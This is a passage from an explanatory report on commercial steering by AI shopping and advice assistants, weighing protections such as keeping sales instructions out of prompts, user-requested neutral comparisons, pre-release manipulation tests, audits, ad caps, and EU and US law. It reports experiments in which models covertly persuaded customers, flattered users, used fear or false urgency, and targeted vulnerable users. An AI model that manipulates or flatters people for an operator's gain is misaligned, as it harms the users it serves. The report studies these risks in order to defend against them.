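Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished between AI that governs society, which he opposes, and AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building different products.

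Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Connor Williams argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from what other Anthropic leaders have said. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the whole industry in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026). He says that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

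Castro points out that the executives' stated positions are close, since all of them say people should stay in control. Their dispute is about a deliberate transfer of power, but gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone deciding on it. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task doesn't rule this out. An institution that leaves enough tasks to AI, such as choosing suppliers, shortlisting job applicants and drafting regulations, may hand over much of its governing without deciding to.

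## Which protections work?

A protection can keep an assistant's aims in line with the user's, make its influence easier to notice, or help someone outside the conversation correct it. The table orders the main proposals by how well researchers have tested them against steering.

| Protection | Premise it attacks | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping sales instructions out of the assistant | Divergence | Experiments on people, large effect |
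| Labels and warnings | Unnoticed influence | Experiments on people, little effect |
| Asking the assistant for a neutral comparison | Divergence | Tests on 12 models, none on people |
| Training on more than immediate approval | Divergence | Simulations and tests on models |
| Testing for manipulation before release | No correction | Experiments on people that measure the danger but no remedy |
| Outside audits of hidden instructions | No correction | Proposals, and tests of software that finds ads |
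| Limits on advertising | Divergence | A mathematical model |
| Laws and voluntary commitments | No correction | Mostly legal argument |

### Keeping the sales pitch out of the advice

The best-supported protection is to avoid instructing the assistant to sell. In the eBook shop, 61% of customers chose a sponsored book when the models were told to persuade them, compared with 27% when the models had no such instruction. The assistant doesn't need to be less persuasive in general, because the risk depends on whose aim the persuasion serves. When a chatbot promoted the better of two investment funds, more people chose that fund than when they had no advice.

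Putting ads on a separate card, as ChatGPT does, achieves only part of this. Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels of commercial influence, and the office assistant could use any of them to promote Alder. It could name Alder, frame the choice so that quick delivery seems to matter more than price, or send the manager's agent to a marketplace where Alder ranks first. Over many months, it could also get the manager used to next-day delivery, until she thinks of it as a need. A label can mark only the first, because the others contain no sponsored item. Even when an item was labeled "Sponsored", the label did little to change what people chose.

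A stricter design would keep all information about sponsors away from the model that writes the answer and choose the ad after the answer is written. Customers would still have to trust the operator to do this, and the operator would lose the extra sales.

### Asking for a comparison

Users can also add their own instructions. Maier and colleagues tried four short ones on the flight-booking assistants whose operator had hinted that they should favour sponsors. The table shows how often the models then recommended the expensive sponsored flight.

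| Request added by the user | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser, not the booking site's | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

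The last request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open models and to zero in the OpenAI models. This result held up when other models judged the replies, but the original rates did not.

Maier and colleagues think the table works by making price stand out, which leaves the model little room to favour anyone. But the user also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. That instruction worked nearly as well without a table, and nobody tested the table without the instruction. The safer conclusion is that models follow a clear criterion from the user over a vague hint from the operator. This protection helps less when people are choosing a novel or an insurance policy, because few simply want the cheapest.

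A general instruction from the operator was much less effective. When the standing instructions told GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, it recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time, down from 45%. The comparison with the user's request isn't quite fair, since that request came close to naming the right flight.

The test was also easier than real shopping in two ways. The operator only gave a hint, and a firm order might have overridden the user's request. The model was also given both flights. If a marketplace leaves Birch out of its results, a neutral table of those results will omit it too.

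The main weakness is that users have to ask for the comparison themselves. In the eBook shop, 78% of customers under active persuasion noticed no bias, so most had no reason to defend themselves. Always asking for a comparison would solve this, because a habit doesn't depend on suspicion. Maier and colleagues therefore recommend teaching the habit in schools, but they tested models, not people, so it is unknown how many pupils would keep it up. They also expect price-comparison sites to limit how much a biased assistant can overcharge. They concede that neither remedy would do much for the user in financial distress to whom the models recommended payday lenders, because that user is in no position to shop around. In that case, they see the developer's safety training as the only protection left.

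### Rewarding more than approval

Changing the reward would protect people who never think to ask. The evidence comes mostly from simulations and tests on models, such as those that found less sycophancy in Opus 4.7 than in Opus 4.6.

The evidence from human studies is indirect. In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, flattery from an AI model made participants less willing to make up after a quarrel, so reducing flattery should help. But participants preferred the flattering model, so a company that reduces flattery may lose users to one that doesn't.

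### Testing models before release

Developers can check a model for manipulation before releasing it. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks with "critical capability levels", which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without added protections. The company sets an alert threshold below each level. When a model reaches the threshold, the company assesses it more closely and draws up a response.

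Akbulut and colleagues' tests are unusually thorough because they use people. On investments, the odds that a participant switched sides were 3.44 times as high when Gemini 3 Pro was told to manipulate them as when they were shown slanted cards. The odds were 2.10 times as high on public policy and 1.42 times as high on food supplements. The researchers also counted uses of eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only a covert goal.

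Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model was more effective at manipulation than the comparison without AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and that it stayed below the alert threshold. The report calls this capability level exploratory. Other developers have begun similar work. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of risk.

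These tests would probably not stop a biased shopping assistant. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers misuse that could cause "large scale harm", and one shop's commission is unlikely to qualify. The tests also examine the model before the shop adds its instruction. The list of eight tactics omits the hedging and thin descriptions that models used against rival products in the eBook shop, so counting tactics would miss them. Measuring whether people changed their minds would catch such methods.

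Google also sets the threshold and judges the result itself. If a model crosses a threshold, the framework lets Google consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few protections. This is reasonable if the aim is to estimate the extra harm from one more release, but it also means one company's weak protections can help justify another's release.

King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these laboratory studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. Google DeepMind has published all the materials needed to repeat the studies, so outsiders could run the same test on a shop's assistant with the shop's own settings.

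### Outside audits

An auditor who could read an operator's hidden instructions could measure their effect directly. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the probability that a system recommends a product with the commercial intervention, minus the probability without it. Suppose the office assistant recommends Alder in 70 of 100 test conversations, and in 45 of 100 after the auditor deletes the lines about commission. The influence is 25 percentage points. The test would detect framing and omission as well as open promotion, if they change what the assistant recommends.

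It needs access that outsiders don't currently have, and deleting instructions won't help if the company trained the bias into the model. Finding influence also doesn't settle what to do about it. Qiu and Mei suggest disclosure when an advertiser has paid, competition law when a platform favours its own products, and better security when a seller has tampered with the system from outside.

Outsiders without access can still scan the answers for advertising. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on replies from four search assistants, including Copilot and Perplexity. Language models had inserted ads into copies of 13,996 of these replies. The researchers then varied how obvious the ads were and how factual or emotional they sounded, as advertisers might to escape detection. Larger detectors trained to find the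 exact words of an ad remained largely reliable, but simpler ones that could run as ad blockers on a user's own device did not. All the ads were artificial, and a program that looks for promoted products can't catch bias by omission.

### Limiting the amount of advertising

A government could cap how much advertising an assistant carries. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) presents an economic model of how a company might respond. In the model, a single company offers several plans and chooses the quality, amount of advertising and price of each. Advertising makes answers less useful, for example by biasing recommendations, but it brings in money, and more when the answers are good.

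In the model, θ (theta) is how much a user values quality, from 0 to 1, and *a* is the intensity of advertising, also from 0 to 1. Full advertising destroys a share δ (delta) of the quality, and λ (lambda) is the advertising revenue that each unit of quality brings in. Users with θ below 0.5 get as much advertising as the cap allows, and the company supplies them with quality

q = (2θ − 1)(1 − δa) + λa,

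or none if the result is negative. The first term is negative for these users, because a good cheap plan would tempt customers on expensive plans to switch to it. The second term is the advertising money that makes serving them worthwhile.

Ji and colleagues' main example sets δ at 0.9 and λ at 0.5. For a user with θ = 0.4, the formula gives these results:

| Cap on advertising | Quality supplied | Share left after ads | Useful quality |
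|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = 1) | 0.48 | 10% | 0.048 |
| 0.78 | 0.33 | 30% | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 55% | 0.077 |
| 0.3 | 0.004 | 73% | 0.003 |
| Total ban (a = 0) | 0 | 100% | 0 |

With a cap of 0.78, the company spends less on this user, but the answers are twice as useful because advertising spoils less of them. At 0.3, advertising spoils little, but hardly any money is left to pay for the service.

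Across all users, consumer surplus (what the service is worth to people minus what they pay) is 0.049 with an advertising cap of 0.78, 0.042 with a ban and 0.032 with no cap. Consumers do better under a ban than with no cap because a ban improves the middle plans. Customers on the most expensive plan, who never see an ad, also gain, because they then have a better alternative and the company has to charge them less to keep them.

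A cap can also hurt consumers. If λ is smaller than 1 − δ, moving from no cap to a slightly restrictive one always lowers consumer surplus. This would happen if full advertising reduced quality by only 30% and λ were 0.2. Nobody has measured the numbers needed to tell which case is realistic. A 90% loss of quality seems far too high for a labelled card below an answer, though it might be realistic for an assistant that recommends whatever pays best.

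The model fits open advertising much better than covert steering, because users in the model know how much the ads worsen each plan and choose accordingly. People who don't notice the damage won't switch plans or insist on a lower price, so the company has less reason to limit the steering. A regulator would also need a way to measure the intensity of advertising inside an answer.

### What European law prohibits

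Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. Its main clause on manipulation has four elements, and all of them must be present:

1. The system uses techniques that work below a person's awareness, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. These techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
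3. Someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

If a real shop used the eBook assistant that was instructed to persuade customers without their noticing, the written instruction would be strong evidence for the first element. That element would be harder to prove if automated testing had instead kept whichever wording sold best. The second would be arguable, since customers would have seen true but one-sided descriptions. For the third, an experiment can show that the instruction changed about 14 choices in 100, but not which 14. The fourth would almost certainly fail, because neither a disappointing eBook nor paying 6% too much for paper is a significant harm.

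Other products could meet the test. The Act's preamble mentions serious effects on people's finances and harm that accumulates over time, which might cover a pension fund whose fees reduce 30 years of savings. A second clause bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways that cause significant harm. An assistant that steers people in financial distress towards payday loans could plausibly fall under this ban. However, the preamble also says that ordinary lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself.

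Experiments can't easily supply the missing proof of harm. Akbulut and colleagues measured smaller effects because, as they point out, inflicting real harm on participants would be unethical. Research can therefore show that a technique works without showing that it is illegal.

Older European consumer law may fit the shopping assistant better. It requires traders to disclose when someone has paid for a higher place in search results, and it doesn't require significant harm. But it protects only consumers, so it wouldn't help a firm that buys office paper.

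The EU AI Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and its chapter on penalties since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (updated 21 October 2026). Most of the remaining rules took effect on 2 August 2026, when enforcement also widened. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum fine for a prohibited practice as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

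Companies must also tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. Clancy reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) that this duty would still start in August 2026, although other deadlines had moved. This disclosure does little against steering, since people in the shopping experiments already knew they were talking to an AI.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, a category that includes software for sorting job applicants but not ordinary shopping assistants. The EU's member states gave the law final approval in June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They were delayed partly because the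 technical standards companies need for compliance were not ready.

### American law and voluntary promises

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 5, but its consumer law requires less proof of harm. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, meaning statements or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A hidden commission fits this definition well. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by other benefits. It has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so overcharging a million shoppers by a few dollars each could count.

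The FTC has used its powers against manipulative design. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. Investigators could examine the web pages in that case, but a biased answer from an AI assistant may exist in only one customer's chat, where it looks harmless.

Disclosure is also the usual remedy for a hidden commission. But an operator might satisfy the law by clearly labeling the commission and still sway most of the customers it would have swayed by hiding it. Flattery that nobody pays for is even harder for the law to address, because the assistant may not have misrepresented anything.

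Proposals in Congress have concentrated on children. Ji and colleagues report that in 2026 Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies about their safeguards on advertising and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors. The ban would give adults no new protection. OpenAI says it already shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, so for ChatGPT the bill would mainly turn a company policy into a legal duty.

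Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that protecting only listed groups will always miss people. Someone who was coping in January may no longer be coping in March, after a divorce or job loss, and no list will include that person. They accept that age is still a useful signal, because a child's conversations often show no sign of the risk. For everyone else, they want systems to respond to signs of vulnerability in the conversation. That could protect far more people, but it requires an assistant that recognises when someone is vulnerable. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model trained on approval used the same ability to single out the users it could exploit.

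The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to set up internal safety teams. This carries out an accord that the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so it is too early to know whether the auditors will examine commercial influence. If they do, they could check whether OpenAI keeps advertising out of ChatGPT's answers, which outsiders can't do now. They would be less likely to see the instructions that a travel site or an office supplier writes for an assistant built on one of these companies' models.
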